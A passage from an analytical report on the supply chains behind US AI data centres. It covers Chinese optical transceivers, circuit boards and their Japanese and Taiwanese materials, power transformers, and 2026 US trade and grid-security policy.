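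Some officials also want to avoid repeating the experience with Huawei, whose equipment American telecoms companies had to remove. Cignal AI objects that American networks only ever contained about $150 million of Huawei equipment. A transceiver ban would therefore be much more disruptive, but the comparison also supports acting early, because the FCC has put the cost of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in smaller American networks at about $5 billion. Transceivers would be simpler to replace, though, because a technician can unplug one in seconds.

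### Factories in Thailand and optics inside the switch

Innolight and Eoptolink have been moving production to Southeast Asia, mainly Thailand, and often do the final assembly and testing for American customers there. This gives buyers some protection because Chinese customs officers cannot stop modules shipped from Thailand, but Beijing could still pressure the parent companies or restrict the parts and equipment their foreign factories need. China already restricts exports of know-how in other industries, including battery materials.

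Whether a US ban would cover the Thai factories depends on how officials write it. A ban on goods made in China would not cover them. A ban on listed companies would apply to Innolight's products wherever they are made, and Cignal AI reads the Reuters report as pointing to this approach. The FCC took a third approach in its recent listings of drones and routers, which covered nearly everything made outside the United States. A similar listing for transceivers would also block new modules from Fabrinet's Thai factories and Coherent's plants abroad, unless the government granted exemptions. One vendor told Fierce Network that nobody makes transceivers in the United States in any volume.

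New brand names would probably not help Chinese suppliers much in avoiding the ban. Innolight uses the name TeraHop for its business outside China, and Cignal AI asks how regulators would treat a TeraHop module with American parts, or an Innolight module that Cisco sells as its own. The FCC addressed at least part of this question in 2025, when it clarified what it means for a company to produce a device, so that companies could not avoid restrictions by rebranding or doing only part of the manufacturing. Regulators would find it harder to deal with a real sale of the Thai factories, as BIS found when Huawei sold Honor.

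New technology could reduce the dependence on Chinese transceivers more than moving production to other countries would. In a normal switch, the electrical signal travels from the main chip to a transceiver at the front of the box, and correcting the distortion it picks up along the way uses power. Co-packaged optics (CPO) shortens this path to a few millimetres by putting the optical components in the same package as the switch chip. Near-packaged optics (NPO) puts them close by on the circuit board.

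CPO moves much of the difficult assembly from module makers to chip packagers such as TSMC, and the United States and its allies are stronger in packaging. When Nvidia announced its first CPO switches in 2025, its partners included TSMC, Fabrinet, Coherent and Lumentum, along with one Chinese supplier of optical parts, TFC. NPO would change less, because the optical unit is still a separate product that a company like Innolight can make. Lee and Cheng describe the two designs as competing for the fastest connections, so the choice between them could affect China's share as much as an FCC rule would.

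Neither design removes the need for indium phosphide lasers. Engineers usually keep the lasers in a separate plug-in unit, away from the hot switch chip, so that a technician can replace a failed laser. According to Cignal AI, Chinese factories assemble some of these units too, and a ban on new designs could cover them. Operators also have to trust a system in which a fault in the optics may mean repairing an expensive switch instead of swapping a small module. Ordinary transceivers will probably still connect most American clusters when the first 3.2T modules arrive in 2028.

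## Printed circuit boards and the materials inside them

Every processor in a data centre sits on a printed circuit board, and every transceiver plugs into one. Mainland China produced about 58% of the world's boards by value in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Prismark in Victory Giant Technology's *The Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The United States produces about 4%. China could therefore slow American AI construction by withholding complex boards, though it does not appear to have tried. But the scarcest materials for AI boards and chip packages come mainly from Japan and Taiwan, and Chinese factories need them too.

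### How a factory builds a board

The basic material of a printed circuit board is copper-clad laminate, a stiff insulating sheet with copper foil on both sides. Manufacturers soak glass-fibre cloth in resin and press it between sheets of foil. The resin insulates, and the glass keeps the sheet from stretching or bending. Laminate accounts for about 30% of the cost of producing a board, according to *Chained to China*, a chapter in the 2025 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

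The board maker etches away most of the copper, leaving thin lines that carry signals. It stacks several etched sheets with half-cured resin between them, then heats and presses the stack until the resin hardens. Machines then drill holes through the board and plate the inside of each hole with copper to connect lines on different layers.

High-density interconnect (HDI) boards pack the lines and holes much closer together and need many rounds of pressing, drilling and plating. The manufacturer starts with a small stack, adds one layer to each side, drills tiny holes with a laser, plates them and repeats. Victory Giant, a leading Chinese maker, reports that it can produce a 36-layer board with 8 layers in the middle and 14 on each side. That takes 15 rounds of pressing, one for the middle and 14 for the outer layers. If 2% of boards failed in each round, only 74% would survive (0.98¹⁵), and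 a fault in the last round would waste all the earlier work.

### Why AI boards are harder to make

A desktop computer's main board usually has four to eight layers. An AI board needs far more because its processors have thousands of contacts, and two lines cannot cross on the same layer. Designers also put sheets of copper between the signal layers so that fast signals do not interfere with each other. Other layers deliver power. An H100 that draws 700 watts at roughly 0.8 volts needs almost 900 amps.

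Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *China’s AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs underneath* that boards for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra servers are heading towards 78 layers. The denser laminates in these boards wear out drill bits ten times faster than normal.

Faster signals also need better insulation, because the material around a copper line absorbs some of the signal's energy. A standard approximation for this loss is:

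loss in decibels per centimetre = 0.91 × frequency in gigahertz × Df × √Dk

Df (the dissipation factor) measures how much of the signal's energy the material turns into heat, and Dk (the dielectric constant) measures how much the material slows the signal. Ordinary board material has a Df of about 0.02 and a Dk of about 4.2, while a very good laminate might have 0.002 and 3.2. An electrical lane carrying 100 gigabits a second has a main frequency of about 27 gigahertz. Every 10 decibels of loss cuts the signal's power to a tenth.

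| Material | Loss over 25 cm | Signal power left | Power left at 200 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laminate | 25 decibels | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| Low-loss laminate | 2.2 decibels | 60% | 36% |

These figures exclude the loss in the copper. At 27 gigahertz, nearly all the current flows within about half a thousandth of a millimetre of the copper's surface, so it has to follow any bumps there. Makers of fast boards therefore want very smooth foil as well as low-loss resin and glass.

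### The smaller board under the chip

A package substrate is a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the much larger server board. The chip packager attaches the processor and its memory to the substrate. Its upper contacts are tiny and close together to match those on the chips, and its lower contacts are far enough apart to connect to the server board. Substrates and server boards usually come from different companies because substrates need finer lines and cleaner factories.

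Substrate makers start with a core of resin and glass cloth and build up thin copper layers on both sides. They separate these layers with an insulating film, nearly always Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), which the Japanese food company Ajinomoto launched in 1999.

The core must expand very little when heated. Suppose a processor unit is 50 millimetres wide and the substrate expands by 10 millionths per degree more than silicon. When an oven heats both by 200 degrees to melt the solder, the substrate grows 0.1 millimetres more than the silicon, roughly the width of one contact. This difference can warp the package or crack its joints.

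Manufacturers prevent this with T-glass, a low-expansion glass cloth from the Japanese company Nittobo. TrendForce reports that it expands by 2.8 millionths per degree, close to silicon's 2.6, and that Nittobo is developing a cloth that would expand by 2.0. Copper and resin expand much more than T-glass or silicon, so a cloth that expands less than silicon can help offset their expansion.

### Who makes the boards and materials

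China's position is strongest in the boards themselves and much weaker in the advanced materials.

| Part | Leading suppliers for AI hardware | Stronger hold |
|---|---|---|
| Server boards | Victory Giant, WUS, Shennan Circuits (China), Gold Circuit Electronics (Taiwan), TTM (US) | China, in part |
| Low-loss laminate | Elite Material (Taiwan), Doosan (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | US allies and Taiwan |
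| Smooth copper foil | Mitsui Kinzoku (Japan) | Japan |
| Low-loss glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan), Taiwan Glass | Japan and Taiwan |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo | Japan |
| Substrate film | Ajinomoto | Japan |
| Package substrates | Ibiden (Japan), Unimicron (Taiwan), AT&S (Austria) | Japan and Taiwan |

Victory Giant grew quickly through its work for Nvidia. It entered the supply chain for Nvidia's H-series chips in 2023 and became a top-tier supplier in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese circuit board supplier Victory Giant jumps Hong Kong share debut*. Its share of global revenue from boards for AI and high-performance computing rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 13.8% in the first half of 2025, the largest of any company. Those figures come from the company's own prospectus. Nvidia does not publish a list of its board suppliers, so outsiders cannot tell exactly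 which Nvidia products depend on Victory Giant.

Other Chinese companies are following. Cao (2026) reports in *China’s circuit-board makers push capex towards record to feed AI boom* that more than 20 board makers had announced expansion plans by July 2026.

China's 58% share counts all factories in the country, whoever owns them. In 2023 foreign-invested companies, many of them Taiwanese, accounted for about two-fifths of China's output, according to the USCC. That left Chinese-owned companies with 30.5% of the world market. Location matters more than ownership in a cut-off, because Beijing can stop exports from any plant in China. But the foreign owners can use their experience in factories elsewhere.

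China makes over 75% of the world's copper-clad laminate but only 7% of the high-speed and high-frequency kinds that advanced computing needs, so its overall market share greatly overstates its position in advanced laminates. Chinese companies are trying to move into the materials that are harder to make, and Stokel-Walker describes a race to dominate copper foil and the tiny drill bits that board factories use.

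### The glass-cloth shortage

AI companies are short of low-expansion glass cloth for package substrates and low-loss glass cloth for fast boards. Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, the two largest suppliers of high-end cloth, do not have enough capacity, and Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, reports that the shortage should last through 2027. But TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) forecasts some relief from mid-2027.

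*The Glass Bottleneck* (2026) reports that glass-cloth prices had risen by 20% to 30% by March 2026, and that delivery times for copper-clad laminate had grown from the usual 8 to 10 weeks to more than 20. The publication is little known, but buyers' behaviour also points to a serious shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Glass cloth could be the next great AI shortage* says that Nvidia, Google and Amazon are competing for Nittobo's cloth, and that Apple reportedly sent representatives to Japan to secure more.

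In November 2026 Nittobo announced another 20 billion yen ($127 million) of investment, which should raise its T-glass capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). That may still not be enough, because manufacturers are doubling the amount of T-glass in the cores of their larger substrates, according to TrendForce. If every substrate used twice as much T-glass, the expanded capacity would supply only 1.8 times as many substrates as in fiscal 2025.

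The sums are small for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so money is not the main obstacle. A new supplier has to find the right glass recipe, melt the glass and draw it into very fine fibres, weave extremely thin cloth, and pass customers' tests. Three Taiwanese companies are trying, but their new capacity will add little usable supply until they reduce defects and pass those tests, according to DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求* (2026). Nittobo has meanwhile turned to one of its biggest competitors, Taiwan's Nan Ya Plastics, which should weave about 20% of Nittobo's cloth by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*.

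Quartz cloth could be a substitute because it expands less and absorbs less of the signal. But it costs more, and it is so hard that it damages drills and lowers yields, so board makers would have to change their equipment.

### Ajinomoto's film and Chinese buyers

The supply of substrate film (ABF) is even more concentrated than that of glass cloth, and Ajinomoto holds more than 95% of the market. The company told substrate makers that it would raise prices by 30% from the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%*. Its profit margin on the film had already risen from 30% in fiscal 2018 to over 50% in fiscal 2025, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026). A third production site will not open until 2032, TrendForce reports, though Ajinomoto may increase output at its existing plants before then.

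Counterpoint Research's *From T Glass Crisis Capacity Erosion* estimates a 20% shortfall at the next stage, ABF substrates, with no output from entirely new factories until 2027. Ibiden plans to invest about 500 billion yen over three years in its electronics business, much of it in substrates for high-performance chips.

In August 2026 Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut their supply of ABF chip packaging film by 30%. China makes less than 5% of the film it needs, according to James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. The cut followed Chinese restrictions on rare-earth exports and may have been retaliation. A commercial motive is at least as plausible, because Ajinomoto had recently decided to prioritize AI and other high-performance chips when allocating its limited supplies, according to Song (2026).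 Many mainland substrate makers supply simpler products, so they would get less film under that policy even without a political motive.

Whatever the reason, the cut revealed a Chinese weakness. Huawei's Ascend processors need package substrates, as Nvidia's do, and a full Japanese embargo on the film would hurt China's AI chip production within months unless its factories had large stocks. The United States would probably need Japan's agreement to use this chokepoint. American buyers depend on the same company but have much less reason to fear that the Japanese government would cut them off.

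### What China could cut off

A Chinese ban on direct sales of boards to the United States would achieve little. American companies imported $786 million of bare boards from China in 2024, 30% of all such imports, according to the USCC. Factories outside mainland China produced boards worth about $36 billion in 2025, so replacing the Chinese imports would take only about 2% of their output. The USCC concludes the disruption would be "localized and short-lived".

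The same chapter's key findings are more alarming. According to them, losing Chinese boards would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, including defence and aviation. The trade figures fit the milder conclusion better, at least for direct imports. Some manufacturers could still have trouble, since each board is custom-made and the lack of a cheap one can delay an expensive product.

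Most Chinese boards that reach the United States arrive inside finished goods, which would make it hard for China to single out American users. A factory in Shenzhen might sell a board to an assembler that makes the same device for customers in Ohio and Germany. When the board leaves the factory, perhaps nobody knows which customer will get it. Chinese officials would have to trace boards through a huge number of assemblers to their final destinations, and companies that wanted to keep their American customers could lie about where their products went.

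Beijing could avoid this tracing by stopping all electronics exports to the United States. But China sold $140.5 billion of electronics to American buyers in 2024, so it would lose far more than the value of the boards. Many Chinese workers would suffer before most American consumers noticed a shortage.

Beijing would also find it hard to keep Chinese circuit boards out of American data centres, because most of the data-centre equipment the US imports now comes from other countries. China's share of these imports fell from 41% in 2020 to 11% in 2025, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America. A Chinese board may go to Mexico or Taiwan before an assembler puts it in a server for Texas. To stop that server, Beijing would need foreign companies to report their customers and obey Chinese law, as its suspended rare-earth controls would have required. It could punish an assembler by cutting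 off its entire supply of Chinese boards, but this would also harm customers in many other countries.

These barriers are much lower for the most advanced AI boards. Nvidia's designs are distinctive, and a board maker works from its customer's design files, so it knows whose board it is making. China's commerce ministry could order the few companies capable of such work to stop supplying Nvidia anywhere in the world. The USCC thinks a similar restriction on HDI boards could slow the expansion of AI data centres that use American technology. An order against Nvidia would also affect its customers in Europe and Asia, but Beijing might accept that if it mainly wanted to hurt the company.

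### How much leverage this gives Beijing

China has apparently never restricted exports of circuit boards. The USCC's account of Chinese controls up to October 2025 covers minerals, batteries and processing know-how, but not boards. Any estimate of a cut-off's effects is therefore much less certain than for rare earths, where car factories stopped.

China made 67% of HDI boards in 2023, but that category includes boards for watches and phones. There is no reliable public figure for its share of the AI boards that are hardest to make. Victory Giant's 13.8% share suggests that no single Chinese company is nearly as dominant as Ajinomoto.

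The USCC says only that replacing Chinese suppliers could take "some time". For AI boards, a rough estimate is about two years. Victory Giant Technology puts the 2025 market for AI-server boards at $16 billion, so if China made 58% of them, other countries would have to replace about $9 billion of output a year. Asian countries other than China and Japan will probably increase their output of all boards by about $5 billion in 2026. At that pace, they would need almost two years to replace China's output, even if every new production line could make AI boards. High prices would speed this up, and factories could switch from simpler products, but the glass-cloth shortage would slow them down.

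Stockpiling boards would not help for long. Boards are small and fairly cheap to store, but each fits only one design, and Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. The metal finish on a bare board can also deteriorate within about a year, making the board harder to solder. Operators could keep using finished servers, so a cut-off would mainly delay new data centres.

Beijing has clear legal power over factories in China, including those owned by American companies such as TTM. As with transceivers, it has less control over Chinese-owned operations abroad, such as the Thai company that Victory Giant bought in 2024 as a manufacturing base.

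Withholding boards would also hurt China considerably. Nvidia is Victory Giant's key customer, according to Bloomberg's *Victory Giant Tops Asia Stocks as Nvidia Link Fuels 600% Surge* (2025), and China has few other buyers for such advanced boards while its own AI chip output remains small. If Japan and Taiwan responded by withholding glass cloth, low-loss laminate or substrate film, Chinese board and chip makers would suffer too. China therefore has leverage over boards for new AI servers, but less than it has over heavy rare earths, where it controls both the materials and the processing.

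### American purchasing rules, tariffs and subsidies

The US government began by restricting its own purchases, when the defence budget law for fiscal 2021 banned the Pentagon from buying circuit boards from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Congress amended the law in December 2021 to postpone the ban until 1 January 2027, although the USCC gives 2023 as the starting date. Officials worry about tampering as well as supply, because someone could hide a malicious component in a board. The ban does not cover commercial data centres.

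Military demand is too small to rebuild the American circuit board industry. It accounts for around 40% of demand for American-made boards and is mostly for specialised products in small quantities. The number of American board makers has fallen from over 2,000 in the 1990s to 145. In March 2023 President Biden authorised the use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government fund industries important to national security, to support the remaining board makers.

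Tariffs have reduced direct imports from China since 2018, when China supplied 46% of American bare-board imports. They have much less effect on boards inside other products, because a Chinese board in a server from Mexico usually avoids the extra duties on Chinese goods.

Members of Congress have proposed a 25% tax credit for companies that buy American-made boards and $3 billion for American manufacturers. Both were still proposals in June 2026, according to China Money Network's *Security Concerns Rise Over Chinese-Made PCBs Beneath Nvidia AI Chips* (2026). The tax credit is probably more useful, because a new factory needs customers for many years after it has spent its grant. Three billion dollars is also modest for this industry. Victory Giant's net assets grew by about 21 billion yuan, or roughly $3 billion, in the first half of 2026, when it sold shares in Hong Kong.

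TTM is already expanding, with new factories in New York and Wisconsin. But American plants will still need low-loss laminate and glass cloth from Asia, and any that open before the shortage eases will have to compete with established board makers for these materials.

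## Power transformers for US data centres

Data centres need large power transformers, which are in short supply in the United States. Developers have increasingly bought them from China to avoid long waits elsewhere. China does not appear to have restricted transformer exports. The main threat to this trade is a US executive order from August 2026, which could bar Chinese transformers and batteries from much of the grid.

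### From the transmission line to the rack

Power companies transmit electricity at high voltage because this takes less current, and the energy a wire wastes as heat rises with the square of the current. Large sites use a three-phase supply, in which the current in each wire is roughly:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

A 100-megawatt data centre draws about 250 amps at 230,000 volts. At 480 volts it would draw about 120,000 amps, and the same wire would waste roughly 230,000 times as much energy. Engineers therefore keep the voltage high for as long as possible and reduce it in stages.

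The transmission line ends at a substation on or near the site, where a large power transformer typically lowers the voltage to about 34,500 volts. Switchgear, which includes circuit breakers and fuses, divides the supply among the buildings and disconnects faulty circuits. Smaller distribution transformers beside each building then lower the voltage to about 480 volts.

The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes if the grid fails, until backup generators start. Finally, power supplies in or near the racks convert the electricity to direct current. Some sites also have much larger outdoor batteries that can store several hours of power.

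The two sizes of transformer have very different markets. Makers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), roughly the number of megawatts a unit can carry. The market figures below are 2025 estimates by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, reported in T&D World's *Report Warns of Worsening Transformer Shortages Amid Rising U.S. Power Demand*.

| | Large power transformer | Distribution transformer |
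|---|---|---|
| Typical rating at a data centre | 100 MVA | 2.5 MVA |
| Units needed for 100 megawatts, without spares | 1 | 40 |
| Growth in US demand since 2019 | 116% | 41% |
| Imports as a share of US supply in 2025 | 80% | 50% |
| Projected US shortage in 2025 | 30% | 10% |

Manufacturers usually design a large power transformer for one site, so they cannot keep many in stock. Distribution transformers are more standardised, so factories can make many to the same design. Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* puts the shortage of large units at 15% for 2026, so it may have eased since 2025.

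### Steel, copper and a test hall

A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which produces a voltage in the other coil. The voltage across a coil is:

voltage = 4.44 × frequency × turns × magnetic flux density × core area

The American grid runs at 60 hertz, and a steel core works well only up to a flux density of about 1.7 tesla. Under those conditions, each turn of wire around a core half a square metre in cross-section can handle about 226 volts. One phase of a 230,000-volt line puts about 133,000 volts across the coil, so the coil needs nearly 590 turns. A higher voltage requires more turns of copper wire or a larger steel core, and a large transformer can weigh well over 100 tonnes.

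A transformer's core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which contains about 3% silicon. Mills roll and heat the steel to align its crystals in the direction that magnetises most easily, which reduces the energy lost each time the magnetic field reverses. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer of this steel.

American transformer makers have responded to steel tariffs by importing more finished cores from Canada and Mexico, according to the trade publication EEPower. Monthly core imports passed $40 million in 2025, up from $10 million in 2018. The tariffs thus gave companies a reason to move core manufacturing out of the United States.

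Skilled workers wind much of a transformer's copper by hand, with layers of paper insulation, and a small mistake can ruin the unit. The factory then dries the coils under vacuum, because moisture weakens the insulation, and fills the tank with oil. Before delivery, engineers test the transformer with pulses of several hundred thousand volts that imitate lightning. Few buildings can house such tests, and workers have to take apart any unit that fails. A company that wants to double its output therefore needs trained winders and another test hall as well as more steel.

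### What the import figures count

The United States imported more than 8,000 "high-power" transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* cites these Wood Mackenzie figures via Bloomberg but does not define "high-power".

Most of these units cannot have been the largest kind. By the Coalition for a Prosperous America's count, all American imports from China in the customs category for transformers were worth $3.6 billion in 2025. Even if the 8,000 units accounted for all of that, their average price would be:

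$3.6 billion ÷ 8,000 = $450,000

A 100 MVA transformer costs several million dollars, but the real average price must be below $450,000, because the category also includes phone chargers and computer power supplies. So the transformers counted are probably mostly medium-sized, with far fewer of the very large ones that take years to arrive.

The growth in large units still appears to be real. Ben Boucher, a supply-chain analyst at Wood Mackenzie, told the energy news site Latitude Media that imports from China had quadrupled since 2023 and that the increase tracked data-centre demand. The Coalition says utilities imported the 8,000 units, but Boucher says utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier federal ban in 2020. His account is more reliable because the import figures come from his firm.

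Estimates of China's share also differ because they count different things. Bloomberg puts it near 30% in certain transformer and switchgear categories. The Coalition puts it at 10% for the whole transformer category, down from 27% in 2020. That category includes chargers and power supplies, so China could easily have lost sales of those to suppliers in other countries while selling more grid transformers. For batteries, Bloomberg's figure of over 40% is lower than the Coalition's 59%, which covers only lithium-ion.

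Mexico was the largest supplier in the broad transformer category in 2025, with $6.3 billion of the $35.4 billion total. Thailand supplied $3.3 billion and Japan $2.4 billion. For high-power transformers alone, the leading suppliers were Canada, Mexico and South Korea, according to Tom's Hardware.

Some Chinese transformers may reach the United States through other countries. China's transformer exports to Vietnam rose by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, and American imports from Vietnam rose by almost the same amount. The Coalition treats this match as a sign of rerouting. The match is worth investigating, but Vietnam also buys transformers for its own grid, and the totals are too broad to show whether the same goods went on to the United States.

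The research firm Sightline Climate puts waits for transformers at up to five years, compared with a normal wait of 24 to 30 months before 2020. Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that waits had doubled or tripled since 2019, to as long as four years, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. The four- and five-year figures are upper limits. The Coalition says waits for large units exceed two years, which is still too long for developers who want to finish a site within 18 months.

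### Were half of the 2026 data centres delayed?

On 1 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that almost half of the American data centres planned for that year were likely to be delayed or cancelled. Its article, *America's AI Build-Out Hinges on Chinese Electrical Parts*, linked this to shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries. Other outlets simplified the claim further. The property news site GlobeSt, for example, said the delays were likely because so much of the equipment comes from China.

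The underlying data came from Sightline, which made a broader and more cautious claim. Its *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) estimated that 30% to 50% of the capacity announced for 2026 would not open by the end of the year. The estimate was global (Utility Dive, 2026).

Sightline tracked 777 large data centres announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, were due to open in 2026. About 5 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 had passed no further milestones. Since construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, Sightline concluded that many would open late. It based this on announcements and building progress, and did not count how many sites were waiting for a transformer.

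Sightline blamed local opposition and limited grid power as well as equipment shortages, according to Latitude Media. A quarter of the 2026 projects had not said how they would get electricity. Cancellations were rare, and Sightline listed only nine.

SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database, rejected the figure in June. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts in the United States. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the hyperscalers' own North American sites at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for sites that other companies build and rent out had changed by less than 5%.

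SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to criticise a rival, and outsiders cannot check either database in full. But its main objection is convincing. Many developers announce an opening date before they have permits, financing or a grid connection, so a missed date is weak evidence about the supply of parts. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new connections, almost five times the state's record demand.

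SemiAnalysis documents delays with varied causes. It now expects an Oracle campus in New Mexico to open in 2029, because the developers struggled to get air-pollution permits for gas turbines and then approval for a gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and local opponents slowed the process further. In New Jersey, late deliveries from a few suppliers delayed the first phase of a data centre for the cloud company Nebius by two months, and installing the cooling equipment took longer still.

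Waiting for transformers delays some projects. Crusoe, which is building a 1.2-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Texas, has refurbished old units from closed power plants as a stopgap, according to the Coalition. But the evidence does not support the claim that half of American data centres stalled in 2026, or that Chinese parts were the main cause of delays.

### Could China exploit the shortage?

A Chinese cut-off would make the transformer shortage much worse, though other countries would still supply most of the market. Suppose China's share of imported large units is 30%, the highest figure reported for any transformer category. With imports at 80% of supply, China would provide 24% of the total. American buyers already get only 85% of what they need, so a cut-off would leave them with:

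0.85 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.65

They would have about 65% of the transformers they wanted, or 78% if China's share of imports is only 10%. Both figures assume that other suppliers could not send more, which is realistic for the first year or two because their order books are full.

Data centres could probably outbid other customers for the remaining units, since electrical infrastructure makes up less than 10% of a data centre's cost. Utilities and new power plants might then wait longer for transformers, which would eventually hurt data centres that need grid power. Transformers already in service would keep working for decades.

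Beijing has shown little interest in withholding transformers. Chinese exports rose 36% in 2025 to a record 64.6 billion yuan ($8.9 billion), according to *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026). The number of units grew by only about 2%, while the average price per unit rose by about a third because China was charging more or selling bigger transformers. China makes about 60% of the world's transformers, but that share includes its large home market, so it is a poor measure of American dependence.

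Chinese state media mocked the August order. *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs* (Chi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who argued that American industry needs the products its politicians want to ban. He did not threaten to cut off supplies.

Batteries give China more leverage, though not mainly over the emergency supply for servers. Five minutes of backup for a 100-megawatt site takes little energy:

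100 megawatts × 5 ÷ 60 hours = 8.3 megawatt-hours

All 16 gigawatts on Sightline's 2026 list would need about 1.3 gigawatt-hours of batteries. American factories can already make 20 gigawatt-hours of cells a year, according to the Coalition. Older lead-acid batteries still meet about 90% of US demand for UPS batteries, but they need antimony, and China has only suspended its ban on selling that metal to the United States.

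A battery that can run the same site for four hours needs 400 megawatt-hours, 48 times as much as the backup supply. Operators want such batteries because a utility may connect a data centre sooner if the centre can draw less power from the grid at busy times. Most of these batteries use lithium iron phosphate, so even American-made cells depend on Chinese cathode material.

MOFCOM's suspended October 2025 controls covered lithium-ion batteries that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram. Lithium iron phosphate cells store less than 200, so the controls would not have stopped exports of most finished storage batteries. But they also covered high-grade cathode material, which could have hurt the American factories meant to make replacements for Chinese cells.

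### The August 2026 order on grid equipment

President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign grid equipment on 26 August 2026. His order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the energy secretary block purchases that involve countries under a US arms embargo. It covers substation transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, battery storage and some UPS systems. Boucher told Latitude Media that 99.9% of the affected imports by value come from China.

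The order does not ban anything until the energy secretary decides that particular equipment poses an unacceptable risk. Bonner (2026), in *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback*, reported on 2 November that it was not yet in effect. The Energy Department has until 24 December to publish rules, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Those rules could apply to any purchase that began after 26 August, so the order may already be discouraging buyers.

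It is unclear how far the order reaches into data centres. It applies to transmission lines of at least 69,000 volts and excludes local distribution, so Boucher first read it as stopping at the substation transformer. That would still include the large units developers buy from China. *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying*, an analysis by the law firm Stoel Rives, points out that the order names UPS systems without a voltage limit. The order may not cover equipment assembled in the United States, even if the parts are Chinese.

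A similar order in May 2020 had little direct effect. The Energy Department issued only one ban under it, covering Chinese equipment at utilities that serve critical military sites, and revoked that ban in April 2021. Yet Boucher says utilities stayed wary of Chinese suppliers, so even a weak order can change what companies buy.

The new order also lets the government require the removal of equipment already in use. Boucher expects officials to do this only for high-risk suppliers, because he estimates that removing every Chinese battery would eliminate 95% of American storage systems.

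The order warns of "digital backdoors" that could give a foreign government remote access. The risk is greatest for equipment with software, such as inverters, which convert a battery's direct current to alternating current. A transformer's coils and core contain no software, but its monitoring equipment may. In January 2026 the Energy Department examined about 30 Chinese inverters and found no evidence of malicious communication equipment, according to a Reuters report cited by Chi. The FCC nevertheless added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List in July.

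Companies in the storage industry want rules based on technical risk instead of country of origin, according to Bonner. Such rules would address the security concern better, but not the other risk covered by the order, that foreign suppliers could cut off supplies to the United States. As with transceivers, a quick ban would itself cause a shortage.

Tariffs already raise the cost of American-made transformers as well as imports, because domestic factories also buy foreign materials, according to pv magazine. The duty on Chinese storage batteries under one trade law rose from 7.5% to 25% in January 2026. But in April the president issued a finding that transformers and their supply chains are essential to national defence, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. The Energy Department has since asked whether efficiency rules for distribution transformers are holding back domestic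 production.

### New factories and ways to need fewer transformers

Several companies are expanding American transformer production, but most of the new capacity will not be available until 2027 or 2028. Siemens Energy plans to start making large power transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027. In September 2025 Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million factory in Virginia, due to open in 2028. South Korea's Hyosung plans to raise capacity at its Memphis plant by more than half by 2028. Eaton is investing $340 million in a South Carolina factory that should begin making smaller transformers in 2027.

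American factories make far too few extra-high-voltage transformers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) says the United States lacks the capacity to make them. That is too strong if it means there is no capacity at all, because Hyosung's Memphis plant already makes units for 765,000-volt lines.

Many developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. Plans for gas plants at American data centres reached 189 gigawatts by mid-2026, about double the total six months earlier, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026). Much of this capacity may never come online, and only 3% of the data centres on Sightline's 2026 list planned to rely entirely on their own power. Small generators can supply a site at medium voltage without a transmission-level transformer. But buyers also wait several years for gas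 turbines, and gas plants need a pipeline, which the New Mexico campus lacked.

Solid-state transformers could replace some of the equipment inside the site. Electronic switches turn the grid's 60-hertz current into pulses at perhaps 20,000 hertz, which pass through a small transformer before other switches convert them to direct current. By the voltage formula, a higher frequency allows a much smaller core. Ferrite, a common core material at such frequencies, works at only about 0.3 tesla, but the core's cross-section can still shrink by a factor of:

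(20,000 × 0.3) ÷ (60 × 1.7) ≈ 59

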